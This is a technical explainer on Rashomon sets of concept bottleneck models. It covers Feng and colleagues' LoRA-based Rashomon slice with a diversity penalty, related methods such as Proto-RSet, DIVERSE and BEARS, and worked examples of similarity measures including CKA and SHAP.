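ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points against 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Retraining only the last layer was nearly as accurate as Proto-RSet and took six minutes longer. This retraining only penalises the unwanted prototypes, so they can keep some influence. None of the methods clearly improved accuracy on the validation images, even though those images had no coloured squares. Proto-RSet let users control what the network based its predictions on, but slightly reduced its accuracy.

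The warning about indispensable prototypes also proved useful. In a network trained on HAM10000, Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the 21 prototypes focused outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. When they removed the tenth, which the program had flagged as indispensable, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. The network was apparently relying on something it shouldn't have used, and no choice of last layer could fix that.

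Proto-RSet can offer new prototypes when a user's demands rule out every model. It picks random patches from the training images, adds them to the list of prototypes and recalculates the ellipsoid. The backbone stays fixed, so the method covers only part of the Rashomon set. The loss limit also applies to the training data and to an approximation that becomes less reliable far from w*.

In principle, the same calculation would work for a CBM's linear label classifier, with concept activations in place of prototype scores. For AwA2, this classifier has 85 × 50 = 4,250 weights, not counting constants, so the full matrix would need only about 72 megabytes. The calculation would describe the good classifiers far more completely than c2y does, and it would find both tiger rules. But it would share c2y's main limit, which is that every member uses the same encoder. For this reason, Feng and colleagues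 criticise methods that vary only the last layer.

### Changing the activations inside a network

In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) make changes deeper in a trained network, without retraining it, by inserting FiLM layers. An image network produces many feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern occurs in the image. A FiLM layer multiplies each map by a number γ and adds a number β, so γ = 1 and β = 0 leave the map unchanged. *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) explains that other values can strengthen a map, erase it or reverse its sign, and that this takes only two numbers per map.

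DIVERSE chooses these numbers with an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, aiming to find networks that match the original's accuracy but make different predictions. The search draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, and repeats. It needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

CMA-ES works poorly with thousands of unknowns, and a network with 1,000 feature maps would have 2,000. According to a summary in the *DIVERSE reviews*, the search therefore works on a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into all the γ and β values. This makes the search feasible, but however long it runs, it can only find good models within a small, randomly chosen part of the possible changes.

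Eerlings and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), chest x-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and CIFAR-10. They report diversity comparable to that of retraining, with less computation. According to the reviewer's summary, all their measures of diversity apply to the final output. The networks had no concept layer, so there were no named concepts to compare. Applying DIVERSE to CBMs would therefore require changing the search score to reward disagreement about concepts.

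### Uncertainty about the concepts themselves

All the CBM methods above except Brown and colleagues' start from a fixed list of concepts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) introduced BC-LLM, which treats the list as unknown. It repeatedly drops a concept from the current set, asks a language model to suggest replacements, and uses the fit to the data to decide whether to accept one. The result is a sample of concept sets instead of a single one. Models built on these sets can use concepts missing from each other's lists, unlike models in a Rashomon slice. BC-LLM depends on the language model both to suggest useful concepts and to judge whether an input has them.

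BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses the reasoning shortcuts of neuro-symbolic models. It trains several models to predict the labels well but differ in their concept predictions, then averages those concept predictions. In the driving example, if some models predict a pedestrian and others a red light, the average is split almost evenly between the two. This disagreement is useful even when most of the models are wrong about the concept, because a person can use it to find which concepts need labels.

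### Ensembles don't need good members

The averaging in BEARS is typical of ensembles, which train several models and combine their predictions. Researchers have long made ensemble members differ on purpose. In 1999, for example, Liu and Yao trained members so that their errors would tend to cancel out. But a diverse ensemble may not supply a diverse sample of the Rashomon set.

An ensemble can be accurate even when its members aren't. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The vote nearly matches a reference model with 90 percent accuracy, but none of the three members would qualify for the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.03, unless far better concept predictions made up for their label errors. Someone who chose one of them for its reasoning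 would lose ten percentage points of accuracy compared with the reference model.

The same caution applies to two CBM systems from 2026, CREDENCE and *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, which combine their parts into one predictor. The accuracy of such a system is that of the combined predictor, so one would have to test each part separately before treating it as a good model.

LoRA-Ensemble, by Mühlematter and colleagues, gives each member small trainable additions to a shared, frozen backbone and combines the members to estimate uncertainty better. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture is similar. Their method differs mainly in its training goal, which is to produce members that are each accurate alone and that differ in their concept activations.

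## How does joint training with a diversity penalty work?

Feng and colleagues train all M members of a slice together (M = 10 in their main experiments), using a loss that is lower when the members' concept activations differ. They don't try to map the whole Rashomon set because most of its models are nearly identical.

The revised version of their paper, dated September 2026 in the *Accepted papers* of TMLR, a machine-learning journal, describes the goal using a geometric idea called packing. A packing is a collection of points that are all at least some distance δ apart. It is full when no other point can be added, which means that every point in the space lies within δ of one in the collection. A full packing of the Rashomon set would therefore include a model within δ of any good model. The number of models this takes depends on δ and the data, so a slice of ten is probably only a partial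 packing, though ten are few enough for a person to compare.

### What the training loss rewards

In the revised version, the loss for the whole slice is

total loss = largest task loss + λ × largest concept loss − α × average diversity

Each maximum runs over the M members, so the largest task loss and the largest concept loss can come from different members. These two terms keep the members accurate, and the third penalizes similarity between them.

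A member's diversity is 1 minus its average similarity to the other M − 1 members. The similarity of two members is the cosine of the angle between their lists of concept activations. It is 1 if the activations have the same proportions, 0 if the lists are at right angles and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Suppose a photograph of a tiger has three concepts (stripes, orange, claws), all present. Member A has activations of (4, 0.5, 0.5) and member B has (0.5, 4, 0.5). Every activation is above zero, so both members are right about all three concepts, but their cosine similarity is only 0.26. If two members are right about every concept, their activations have the same signs, so their similarity can't fall below 0. It can be negative only if at least one member gets a concept wrong, which the concept loss penalises.

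The penalty affects concept reliance only indirectly. If both classifiers gave the three concepts equal weight, stripes would contribute most to A's score for "tiger" and orange would contribute most to B's. But the classifiers also learn their weights. With weights of 0.25, 2 and 2, each concept contributes 1 to A's score, and with weights of 2, 0.25 and 2, each contributes 1 to B's. The two members would then rely on the concepts in the same way despite having very different activations. Low similarity in training therefore doesn't guarantee different reasoning, and one has to measure concept reliance separately.

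A low average similarity is also a weaker condition than a packing, which requires every pair to be far apart. Ten members form 45 pairs, so if two members were identical and every other pair had a similarity of 0, the average would be only 1/45, or about 0.02.

### Why the worst member counts

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reference model has a joint loss of 0.21, λ is 1 and the threshold for membership is 0.24. An invented slice of three might have these losses:

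| Member | Task loss | Concept loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The largest task loss is 0.17 and the largest concept loss is 0.08, which add up to 0.25. If the average similarity is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the total loss is 0.25 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.05.

Now suppose that the task losses change to 0.08, 0.08 and 0.30. Their average stays the same, so a loss based on averages would not change, although C is now far outside the Rashomon set. This could be acceptable in an ensemble, but each member of a slice has to be a good model on its own. The largest task loss rises from 0.17 to 0.30, so training discourages the change.

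The sum of the two maxima is at least as large as each member's joint loss, so if the sum is below the threshold, every member qualifies. They can all qualify even when it isn't, as in the table, where the sum is 0.25 and all three members qualify.

Because of the maximum, the task term corrects only the member with the largest task loss at each step, and the concept term corrects only the one with the largest concept loss. The diversity term acts on all members. If a member loses too much accuracy as it becomes more diverse, it eventually has the largest loss, and the accuracy terms then correct it. The revised version reports that the losses of all members converged smoothly on CIFAR-10 and AwA2, though one might expect this way of training to be unstable.

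*How to Fill the Optimum Set?* (2022) found that adding a diversity term to the loss of a neural network ensemble often made the individual networks less accurate. The ensemble's accuracy fell from 92.0 percent with no diversity term to 91.4 percent with a weight of 0.1 and 90.5 percent with a weight of 0.9. The paper proposes looking for diversity only among networks that already minimise the training loss. The better of its two variants of this method kept the accuracy at 92.0 percent and was slightly more diverse than the ensemble trained without a diversity term.

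The slice loss is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in diversity can still outweigh a drop in accuracy, even in the worst member. Each model therefore has to pass the membership test on validation images after training.

### Cross-entropy in place of error counts

The membership test in the revised version counts wrong labels and wrong concepts, but the training loss uses cross-entropy. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change to a weight usually changes no predictions, so the error count can't be used to find that direction, whereas cross-entropy changes whenever the predicted probabilities do.

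Low cross-entropy also guarantees few errors. When a model outputs the wrong label, its probability for the correct one is at most one half, so the cross-entropy for that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average cross-entropy is 0.07, at most about 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A concept activation on the wrong side of zero also has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2.

Training is stricter than the test because a correct concept prediction can still have a high loss. An activation of 0.5 for "orange" counts as correct, but its cross-entropy is 0.47, compared with 0.02 for an activation of 4. The concept loss therefore discourages the kind of difference that A and B showed in the tiger photograph.

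Training can get around this conflict by scaling up the activations, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on their overall size. If A's activations grow fourfold, from (4, 0.5, 0.5) to (16, 2, 2), its similarity to B stays at 0.26, while its average concept loss falls from 0.32 to 0.08. On images where a member gets a concept wrong, larger activations raise the loss, which limits how much scaling helps.

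The two versions of the paper also weigh diversity differently. In the first version, the loss was

total loss = largest task loss + λ × (largest concept loss − α × average diversity)

The two formulas are identical when λ = 1, the value the first version used for most datasets. For CUB, the first version set λ to 4 "to ensure diversity", which quadrupled the weights of both the diversity term and the concept loss. In the revised formula, λ no longer multiplies the diversity term, so the two versions would train different slices on CUB even with the same λ and α.

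### One backbone with small additions

The main backbone in the first version is ViT-S/16, a pretrained vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, describes each patch with 384 numbers and passes these through 12 blocks. Each block has a self-attention step, which uses four weight matrices to update each patch's description with information from the other patches. The query and key matrices determine how much each patch draws on each of the others, the value matrix determines what information the patch receives, and the projection matrix processes the result.

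Feng and colleagues freeze the backbone and share it among all members. Each member adds its own low-rank adaptation (LoRA) matrices to the four attention matrices in every block. If W is a frozen matrix and x its input, the member computes

Wx + U(Vx)

where V reduces the 384 numbers in x to r numbers, and U expands these to 384 again. The number r is the rank, and the first version sets it to 8. A full matrix has 384 × 384 = 147,456 weights, while U and V together have 384 × 8 + 8 × 384 = 6,144, or about 4 percent as many. The saving limits what a member can change, because the addition can depend on only eight combinations of the 384 inputs.

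When member m classifies an AwA2 photograph, the steps are:

1. The photograph passes through the 12 frozen blocks, with m's LoRA matrices added in each.
2. The concept heads of m turn the resulting 384 numbers into 85 concept activations.
3. The label classifier of m turns the 85 activations into scores for the 50 species.

The heads and classifiers are linear layers in these experiments, although the design also allows a small network for each concept. Because the additions start in the first block, the members can differ in how they detect a concept.

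*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) also restricts the additions to the attention matrices, and argues that self-attention is so nonlinear that small changes to it can produce diverse networks. But the approach doesn't depend on transformers. For ResNet-18, a convolutional backbone, the first version replaces LoRA with Conv-Adapters, small trainable modules that run in parallel with each convolutional layer.

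On AwA2, ten members have a total of 2.7 million trainable parameters, compared with 217.0 million for ten fully trained networks. The first version's settings roughly reproduce the 2.7 million figure. Vision transformer software often stores the query, key and value matrices as one matrix with 384 inputs and 1,152 outputs, for which rank-8 LoRA needs 12,288 parameters. The projection adds 6,144, making 18,432 per block and about 221,000 per member. The concept heads and classifier add about 37,000 per member, so ten members have about 2.6 million.

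The parameter count for CUB seems to be out of date in the revised version. Both versions give 2.9 million, but the revised one raised the rank from 8 to 32, which should quadruple the size of the LoRA matrices to about 8.8 million parameters. These matrices alone would be about 4 percent of the baseline's 217.3 million, while the revised version reports less than 2 percent for every dataset.

### A schedule for α that hardly moves

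Feng and colleagues adjust α during training, following the 2020 work on diverse ensembles by Zhang and colleagues. After each step, the next value is

α = σ(mean absolute gradient of the total loss)

where σ is the logistic function and the mean runs over all the parameters of the concept heads. Gradients are typically large early in training and shrink as the loss levels off. The schedule should thus push hard for diversity at first and then shift the emphasis towards accuracy.

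An absolute gradient can't be negative, so α always lies between 0.5 and 1. With a mean absolute gradient of 0.1, α is 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.525. For α to reach 0.9, the mean would have to be about 2.2. This is unlikely with a frozen, pretrained backbone, especially if the concept loss is an average over 85 concepts, because each concept's weights then affect only a small part of the loss.

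The revised version is inconsistent about the starting value of α, which is near the upper bound in its description of the schedule but around 0.5 in its sensitivity analysis. The first version explains that α usually starts close to 1, but starts between 0.5 and 0.6 here because the frozen backbone makes the gradients smaller. The formula supports the lower value.

In practice, α therefore changes very little. A fall from 0.525 to 0.5 reduces the pressure for diversity by about 5 percent, and α can't drop below 0.5, so the pressure never disappears. A constant α of 0.5 would probably give much the same slice. Like the schedule, it would spare the user a separate search for α on each dataset.

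### Keeping one member in memory at a time

Joint training normally needs a lot of memory. The training program runs a forward pass from image to output, then a backward pass from the loss to the weights to work out how each weight should change. The program has to store many of the forward pass's intermediate results because the backward pass uses them. The slice loss depends on all ten members at once, so the obvious approach is to store these results for every member.

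Gradient checkpointing is a standard way to save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Programs usually apply it to groups of layers within one network. Feng and colleagues apply it to whole members, and call this model-axis checkpointing. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program runs each member on the images in turn, keeps its concept activations and label scores, and discards everything else.
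2. It computes the total loss from the outputs of all the members.
3. It takes the members one at a time, repeats the forward pass, runs the backward pass and discards the intermediate results before moving on to the next.

For a batch of 64 AwA2 images, the outputs that checkpointing keeps from ten members total 64 × 10 × (85 + 50) = 86,400 numbers, or about a third of a megabyte. The members can therefore occupy memory one at a time even though the penalty compares all of them at every step, and the result is the same as without checkpointing.

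Peak memory on AwA2 fell from 37.09 GiB for ten fully trained networks to 2.81 GiB for the slice. The revised version also tests how much each technique contributes. On CUB, it gives the following amounts of memory for ten members:

| Trainable weights | Without checkpointing | With checkpointing |
|---|---|---|
| all | 37.75 GiB | 6.84 GiB |
| LoRA matrices, heads and classifiers | 24.75 GiB | 2.81 GiB |

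Checkpointing alone reduces memory use by 82 percent, LoRA alone by 35 percent, and the two together by 93 percent. Feng and colleagues explain that LoRA reduces the memory needed for parameters and the optimiser, while checkpointing reduces the memory needed for intermediate results.

That explanation is incomplete. A trainable parameter typically takes 16 bytes, four each for the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. For 217.3 million parameters, that is only about 3.2 GiB, but LoRA alone saved 13 GiB. Most of the saving must therefore come from storing fewer intermediate results. This makes sense because the backward pass needs a layer's input mainly to update that layer's weights, and frozen weights need no update.

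The first version calls x2c, the baseline that trains ten full networks jointly with a diversity penalty, less practical because it has far more trainable parameters than the slice. It also lists x2c's memory use as 37.09 GiB, but the 6.84 GiB entry in the table above appears to describe much the same setup with checkpointing. If so, most of x2c's disadvantage in memory would come from not using checkpointing, which works for it too. LoRA would still reduce memory use further and make the trained members much smaller to store.

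### The cost in time

Although the members share a backbone, every image has to go through it once per member, because each member changes the computation from the first block on. Checkpointing adds a second forward pass, but not computing gradients for the frozen weights saves roughly as much work. On AwA2, the slice took about as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as retraining. On CUB and CIFAR-10, it took about 35 percent longer.

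The slice needs many more epochs, however. The revised version gives the time per epoch and the number of epochs until convergence, and multiplying them gives an estimate of the total:

| Dataset | Method | Time per epoch | Epochs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | retraining | 106 s | 46 | 1.4 hours |
| CUB | Rashomon slice | 143 s | 251 | 10 hours |
| AwA2 | retraining | 843 s | 34 | 8 hours |
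| AwA2 | Rashomon slice | 833 s | 176 | 41 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | retraining | 702 s | 61 | 12 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Rashomon slice | 954 s | 290 | 77 hours |

The slice takes about five to seven times as long in total. Feng and colleagues attribute the additional epochs to LoRA, citing earlier evidence that training with it is slower than training all the weights. The loss probably contributes too, because if ten members are about equally good, each has the largest task loss in only about one step in ten and so rarely receives a correction to its label predictions. The running times don't show how much each cause contributes.

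Feng and colleagues argue that memory is the more basic constraint. An L40 graphics card with 48 GB of memory can hold at most 12 of the fully trained models at once, but at least 50 members of a slice. The memory limit matters for joint training but not for retraining, which can produce its models one at a time.

Training time would also limit the size of a slice long before memory did. Fifty members need about five times as much computation per epoch as ten, so training them on AwA2 would take more than eight days on the same card, even if the number of epochs stayed at 176.

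## How is the difference between models measured?

The diversity penalty pushes the members' concept activations apart, but members with different activations can still base their labels on the same concepts. Feng and colleagues therefore also compare the members' labels and how much each concept matters to those labels. Every measure except concept coverage compares two members on the same test images, and the published figure is the average over all pairs.

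### Different labels

Hamming distance is the share of test images on which two models output different labels:

Hamming distance = (images with different labels) / (all test images)

This measure detects only predictive multiplicity. The stripes classifier and the orange-and-forest classifier from the earlier example use different concepts, but the distance between them is 0 on the three animals in their data.

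The first version treats a larger distance as better, which is questionable for a set of accurate models. Models that make more errors can disagree more, so a method can score higher simply because its models are less accurate.

The average over pairs also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across images. Suppose that, on average, two models out of a set of ten disagree on 2 percent of the images. If each model is alone in misclassifying its own 1 percent of the images, at least two models disagree on 10 percent of the images. If the models instead split five against five whenever they disagree, they disagree on only 3.6 percent.

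Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measure the difference between models with ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models in a set give different labels. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random factors such as their starting weights. Among CIFAR-10 networks with around 86 percent accuracy, ambiguity reached about 50 percent. Adding a model can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so this figure isn't comparable with one for a set of ten models.

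Apicella and colleagues also calculated the share of model pairs that disagreed on each input. On several datasets, the models agreed on most inputs, and a small group of inputs accounted for most of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the models disagreed across a broader part of the test set. On these two datasets, loosening the accuracy requirement raised ambiguity at first but hardly changed how much the networks' explanations overlapped, so measures of label disagreement and measures of explanation overlap can't replace each other.

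### Cosine similarity of the activations

For two lists of concept activations a and b, cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Suppose models A and B process a photograph of a tiger:

| Model | stripes | orange | flippers | ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
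| B | 0.5 | 4 | −4 | −0.5 |

Each of the four products is 2, so a · b is 8. The squared entries in each list add up to 32.5, so the similarity is 8 / 32.5, or about 0.25. But both models predict that stripes and orange are present and that flippers and ocean are absent. They differ only in the confidence they assign to each concept.

A low cosine similarity doesn't show that two models disagree about which concepts are present, because models that agree can have a lower similarity than models that disagree. For a tiger, activations of (4, 4, −4, −4) and (4, 4, 4, −4) have a similarity of 0.5, although only the second model predicts the third concept, flippers.

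### CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks in 2019, compares relations between images instead of the activations themselves. Let C be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each of n images and a column for each concept. The linear version starts from the Gram matrix

K = C Cᵀ

whose entry for images i and j is the dot product of the model's activations for those images. The entry is large and positive when the model gives both images strong activations with the same signs. The next step centres the matrix:

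K̄ = H K H, with H = I − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ

This has the same effect as subtracting each concept's mean activation at the start. CKA is then the cosine similarity of the two models' centred matrices:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄₁(i, j) K̄₂(i, j) / (‖K̄₁‖ ‖K̄₂‖)

Here ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

For the tiger photograph, B has the same activations as A, except that the values for "stripes" and "orange" are swapped, as are those for "flippers" and "ocean". If the same holds for every image, a whale might have activations (−2, −1, 3, 1) in A and (−1, −2, 1, 3) in B. The dot product of tiger and whale is then −8 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 4 = −14 for A and −0.5 − 8 − 4 − 1.5 = −14 for B. The two are equal because the swaps only change the order of the terms.

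In matrix form, C₂ = C₁P, where P is the matrix that performs the swaps. Because PPᵀ is the identity matrix,

K₂ = C₁ P Pᵀ C₁ᵀ = C₁ C₁ᵀ = K₁

and CKA is 1. The same calculation works for any rotation or reflection of the activations. Cosine similarity changes under these operations because it compares "stripes" with "stripes" and "orange" with "orange". An extreme case is a model that reverses the sign of every activation, and so contradicts the original about every concept. Its cosine similarity to the original is −1, but its CKA is 1.

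If A and B are both accurate, B can only be a swapped copy of A on every image when the paired concepts always occur together. To see how much this matters, suppose that both models are right about every concept on every image, and that their activations always have the same sizes as in the tiger photograph. Their cosine similarity is then 0.25 on every image, but their CKA depends on the data:

| How the concepts occur | Cosine similarity | CKA |
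|---|---|---|
| stripes always with orange, flippers always with ocean | 0.25 | 1 |
| independently, each in half of the images | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In the first case, the models carry the same information under different names. In the second, A's activations separate images mainly by stripes and ocean, and B's mainly by orange and flippers, so CKA falls almost to zero. But a low CKA doesn't prove that the models reason differently either, because they still agree on every concept, and their label classifiers could cancel the difference with suitable weights.

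The two measures also moved in opposite directions when Feng and colleagues enlarged a slice for the CUB birds from 10 to 25 members. Cosine similarity fell and CKA rose. One would expect this if the members increasingly shifted their confidence among overlapping concepts, such as a blue back and blue wings, but the two averages alone can't confirm it.

### SHAP importance

SHAP divides a model's output for an image among the concepts. For each concept, it compares the output with and without that concept's actual value and averages the difference over combinations of the other concepts. To leave a concept out, SHAP replaces its value with values from a set of background images.

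For a linear label classifier, the result is a short formula. Let the score for a class be

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₚaₚ

where aⱼ is the activation of concept j, wⱼ its weight and b a constant. When concept j is missing, it contributes wⱼāⱼ on average, where āⱼ is its mean activation over the background images. Restoring the actual value changes the score by wⱼ(aⱼ − āⱼ). This change is the same whichever other concepts are missing, so averaging leaves it as it is:

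SHAP score of concept j = wⱼ (aⱼ − āⱼ)

The derivation assumes that the concepts are independent, since it fills in missing values without regard to the remaining concepts. It might, for example, combine a tiger's stripes with a dolphin's colour. The formula also holds only for the raw class score, because the conversion from scores to probabilities isn't linear.

The formula explains a puzzling result in the first version of the paper. For one member, "plankton" had a negative weight for "tiger" and a low activation on a tiger photograph, yet its SHAP score was strongly positive. The photograph shows less sign of plankton than the average image, so the activation minus the mean is negative, and multiplying it by the negative weight gives a positive score. For example, a weight of −0.5, an activation of −6 and a mean of −2 give a score of +2. The paper instead suggests that SHAP's approximations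 or correlated concepts might be responsible.

SHAP similarity is the cosine similarity of two models' lists of SHAP scores. Since each score is a product, it mixes what a model detects with how the model uses it. Suppose all the mean activations are zero. The three cases below differ as follows:

- In the first, A and B have their activations from the tiger photograph, and both use the weights (1, 1, −1, −1).
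- In the second, they keep those activations, but A's weights equal B's activations and B's weights equal A's.
- In the third, both have activations of (2, 2, −2, −2), with weights of (2, 0.25, −0.25, −2) for A and (0.25, 2, −2, −0.25) for B.

| Activations | Weights | SHAP scores of A | SHAP scores of B | Activation similarity | SHAP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| different | same | (4, 0.5, 0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4, 4, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
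| different | different, and compensating | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.25 | 1 |
| same | different | (4, 0.5, 0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4, 4, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |

Models can have identical SHAP scores even if they detect the concepts differently or weigh them differently. Telling which is the case also requires looking at their activations.

Another weakness of SHAP scores for raw class scores is that they can differ between models that make identical predictions. Adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class shifts all the class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change. In the report's first tiger example, "stripes" had a weight of 1.5 for "tiger" and −1.5 for "lion". Weights of 2.5 and −0.5 would give the same predictions, but the SHAP score of "stripes" for "tiger" would be two thirds larger.

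SHAP similarity also depends on how one combines the scores from many images into one list per model, which the first version doesn't specify. For a linear classifier, a plain average over the background images would give every concept a score of zero, because departures from the mean cancel. Averaging absolute values avoids this. SHAP similarity then lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the two models share almost no important concepts.

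### Run-to-run variation

In most uses, SHAP is an estimate that depends on random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the estimate varies when the model and the input stay the same. They used four tabular datasets on income, credit and diabetes, and five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. For each input, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, and compared every pair of runs.

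One study compared the differences between models with those between simulated rankings, made by randomly perturbing a shared order. For the neural network FT-Transformer, the three most important features differed by more than this benchmark in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The highest figure came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, where even the most important feature changed in 42.9 percent of comparisons. The Euclidean distance between the lists of scores, however, almost never exceeded its own benchmark. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder features of similar importance.

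The benchmarks are reference points that Hwang and colleagues chose, not significance tests, so different benchmarks would give different percentages. The change in the most important feature is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on any benchmark.

They also retrained the models and compared the explanations from different training runs. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones, rerunning SHAP changed them more. Anyone who compares two models using a single SHAP run for each could therefore mistake estimation noise for a difference between the models.

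Using cluster centres as the background instead of random rows nearly removed the variation between runs. However, on Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 percent of the resulting explanations differed from a reference based on the full training data by more than the benchmark for the top three features. The explanations were stable because they were consistently calculated against a background slightly different from the full training data.

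A CBM with a linear label classifier can avoid the problem. Its SHAP scores depend on the background only through the mean activations, which can be calculated exactly from all the training images. If activations have a standard deviation of 4, each mean estimated from a random sample of 100 images would typically be off by about 0.4. This error could reorder concepts with similar scores but would rarely affect a dominant one.

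The dropout baseline gives a rough check on the noise in the CBM experiments. Its members are near copies of one model, and the first version reports an average SHAP similarity of at least 0.99 for them on every dataset. If each member's scores came from a separate SHAP run, noise can't explain similarities far below 0.99. If all members shared the same background sample, the check is weaker, but the sampling couldn't have created differences between them.

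### Concept coverage

Concept coverage takes the ten concepts with the highest SHAP importance for each member and counts the distinct concepts on all the lists together:

coverage = | T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ T_M |

where T_m is the top-ten list of member m. For a slice of ten it lies between 10 and 100, or the length of the concept list if that is shorter. It is easy to understand, but it gives the tenth concept as much weight as the first and ignores everything below.

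Suppose two models both assign 50 percent of the importance to "stripes" and 42 percent to "orange". Each spreads the remaining 8 percent over eight minor concepts that the other doesn't use. Their coverage is 18 out of a possible 20, although they reason almost identically and their SHAP similarity is 0.998. Now suppose both models use the same ten concepts, but one assigns 91 percent to "stripes" and the other assigns 91 percent to "orange", with 1 percent for each remaining concept. Coverage is 10, the lowest possible value, while SHAP similarity is only 0.02.

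The dropout members on AwA2 resemble the first of these cases. Their average SHAP similarity was 0.999 in the first version, but their lists contained 19 distinct concepts instead of ten. Hwang and colleagues found rankings much less stable than the scores behind them, so coverage is also more sensitive to noise than SHAP similarity.

Random concept lists would also have high coverage. If each of ten members had ten concepts drawn at random from the 85 in AwA2, the expected coverage would be about 61, slightly above the 59 that the first version reports for its slice. High coverage alone therefore can't rule out that the slice's lists are random. One also has to check whether the concepts make sense for the label and whether the model depends on them.

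On CelebA, coverage is six for any set of models, because every top-ten list includes all six concepts. Even a model that used only one concept would have a coverage of six, so this value doesn't support the first version's interpretation that the models rely on the same full set of concepts.

Reporting several cut-offs would help. Apicella and colleagues did this for a related measure, the share of the most important input features that two networks have in common, using the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent of features. They included only inputs to which both networks gave the same label. The overlap changed with the cut-off, but the ranking of the training conditions mostly stayed the same.

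### Clusters in the average

The average similarity over all pairs of members can't show whether a slice consists of a few groups. If a slice of ten consists of five sets of two identical members, and members from different sets have a SHAP similarity of 0, only 5 of the 45 comparisons have a similarity of 1. The average is then 0.11, which makes the slice look very diverse even though it contains only five ways of reasoning. If the slice instead consists of two such groups of five identical members, the average is 20/45, or 0.44, the same as for ten distinct members that each have a similarity of 0.44 to every other.

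The standard deviation over pairs helps to distinguish ten members that form five identical pairs, where it would be 0.31, from ten members with a uniform similarity of 0.11, where it would be zero. It would be more direct to list each member's similarity to its nearest neighbour, or to print the whole table of 45 values, which Feng and colleagues calculate anyway before averaging.

### Which measures are independent of the training?

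The diversity penalty uses the cosine similarity of the activations, and the revised version also reports this similarity as a result. A low value shows that training achieved its target but is weak evidence that the members reason differently. CKA uses the same activations but is a somewhat more independent test, because the penalty doesn't optimise it directly. SHAP similarity and coverage are better tests because they also depend on the label classifiers, whose weights could have cancelled the differences in activations.

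The first version also compares weights, in a separate analysis of where in the network the members differ. It adds a member's LoRA update to an attention matrix and finds the 16 input directions that the resulting matrix stretches most (its leading right singular vectors), then calculates the cosine similarity of these directions between members. The members share the frozen part of each matrix, which makes some similarity inevitable. A low value can also exaggerate a difference, because a tiny change in the weights can swap the order of two directions that a matrix stretches almost equally.

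## Do the models disagree about the concepts themselves?

Two CBMs that process the same photograph of a tiger can disagree about whether it has stripes (the concept's presence), how confident they are in the stripes (its strength), or how much the stripes count towards the label (their reliance on it). Only a disagreement about presence means that one of them is wrong about the picture. Any of the three can cause low SHAP similarity.

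### Presence

If two models both have a concept accuracy of a, each is wrong on a share 1 − a of the concept labels. As with label errors, they disagree most when their errors never coincide, so

share of concept labels on which they disagree ≤ 2(1 − a)

In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues report an average concept accuracy of 98.85 percent for the slice on AwA2. On average, two members can therefore disagree on at most 2.3 percent of the labels, or about two of the 85 concepts per image.

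On CUB, the slice's concept accuracy was 89.98 percent in the same version, so the limit is about 20 percent, or 62 of the 312 concepts. That is a lot, because few of the 312 are present in any one bird. The concepts fall into 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025, *SUB*). If a typical bird has one attribute from each group, 284 of the 312 are absent, and a model that always answers "absent" is right 91 percent of the time. This estimate is rough, but it means a concept accuracy of 90 percent can't show that the members detect the same concepts, or even that they detect many.

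The first version illustrates both situations with heatmaps of the predicted concepts. For a tiger and a blue whale from AwA2, the ten members mostly agree about which concepts are present. For a lazuli bunting from CUB, they all detect "blue primary color" but are split on "black wing color". Feng and colleagues chose the concepts in the bunting figure because the members predicted them with high probability, which favours concepts they agree on. Counting how often the signs of two members' activations differ across the test set would answer the question much better than three photographs.

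### Strength and reliance

On AwA2, the members agree on nearly every sign, so the diversity penalty acts mostly on strength. Strength can still affect the label because the classifier uses the raw activations.

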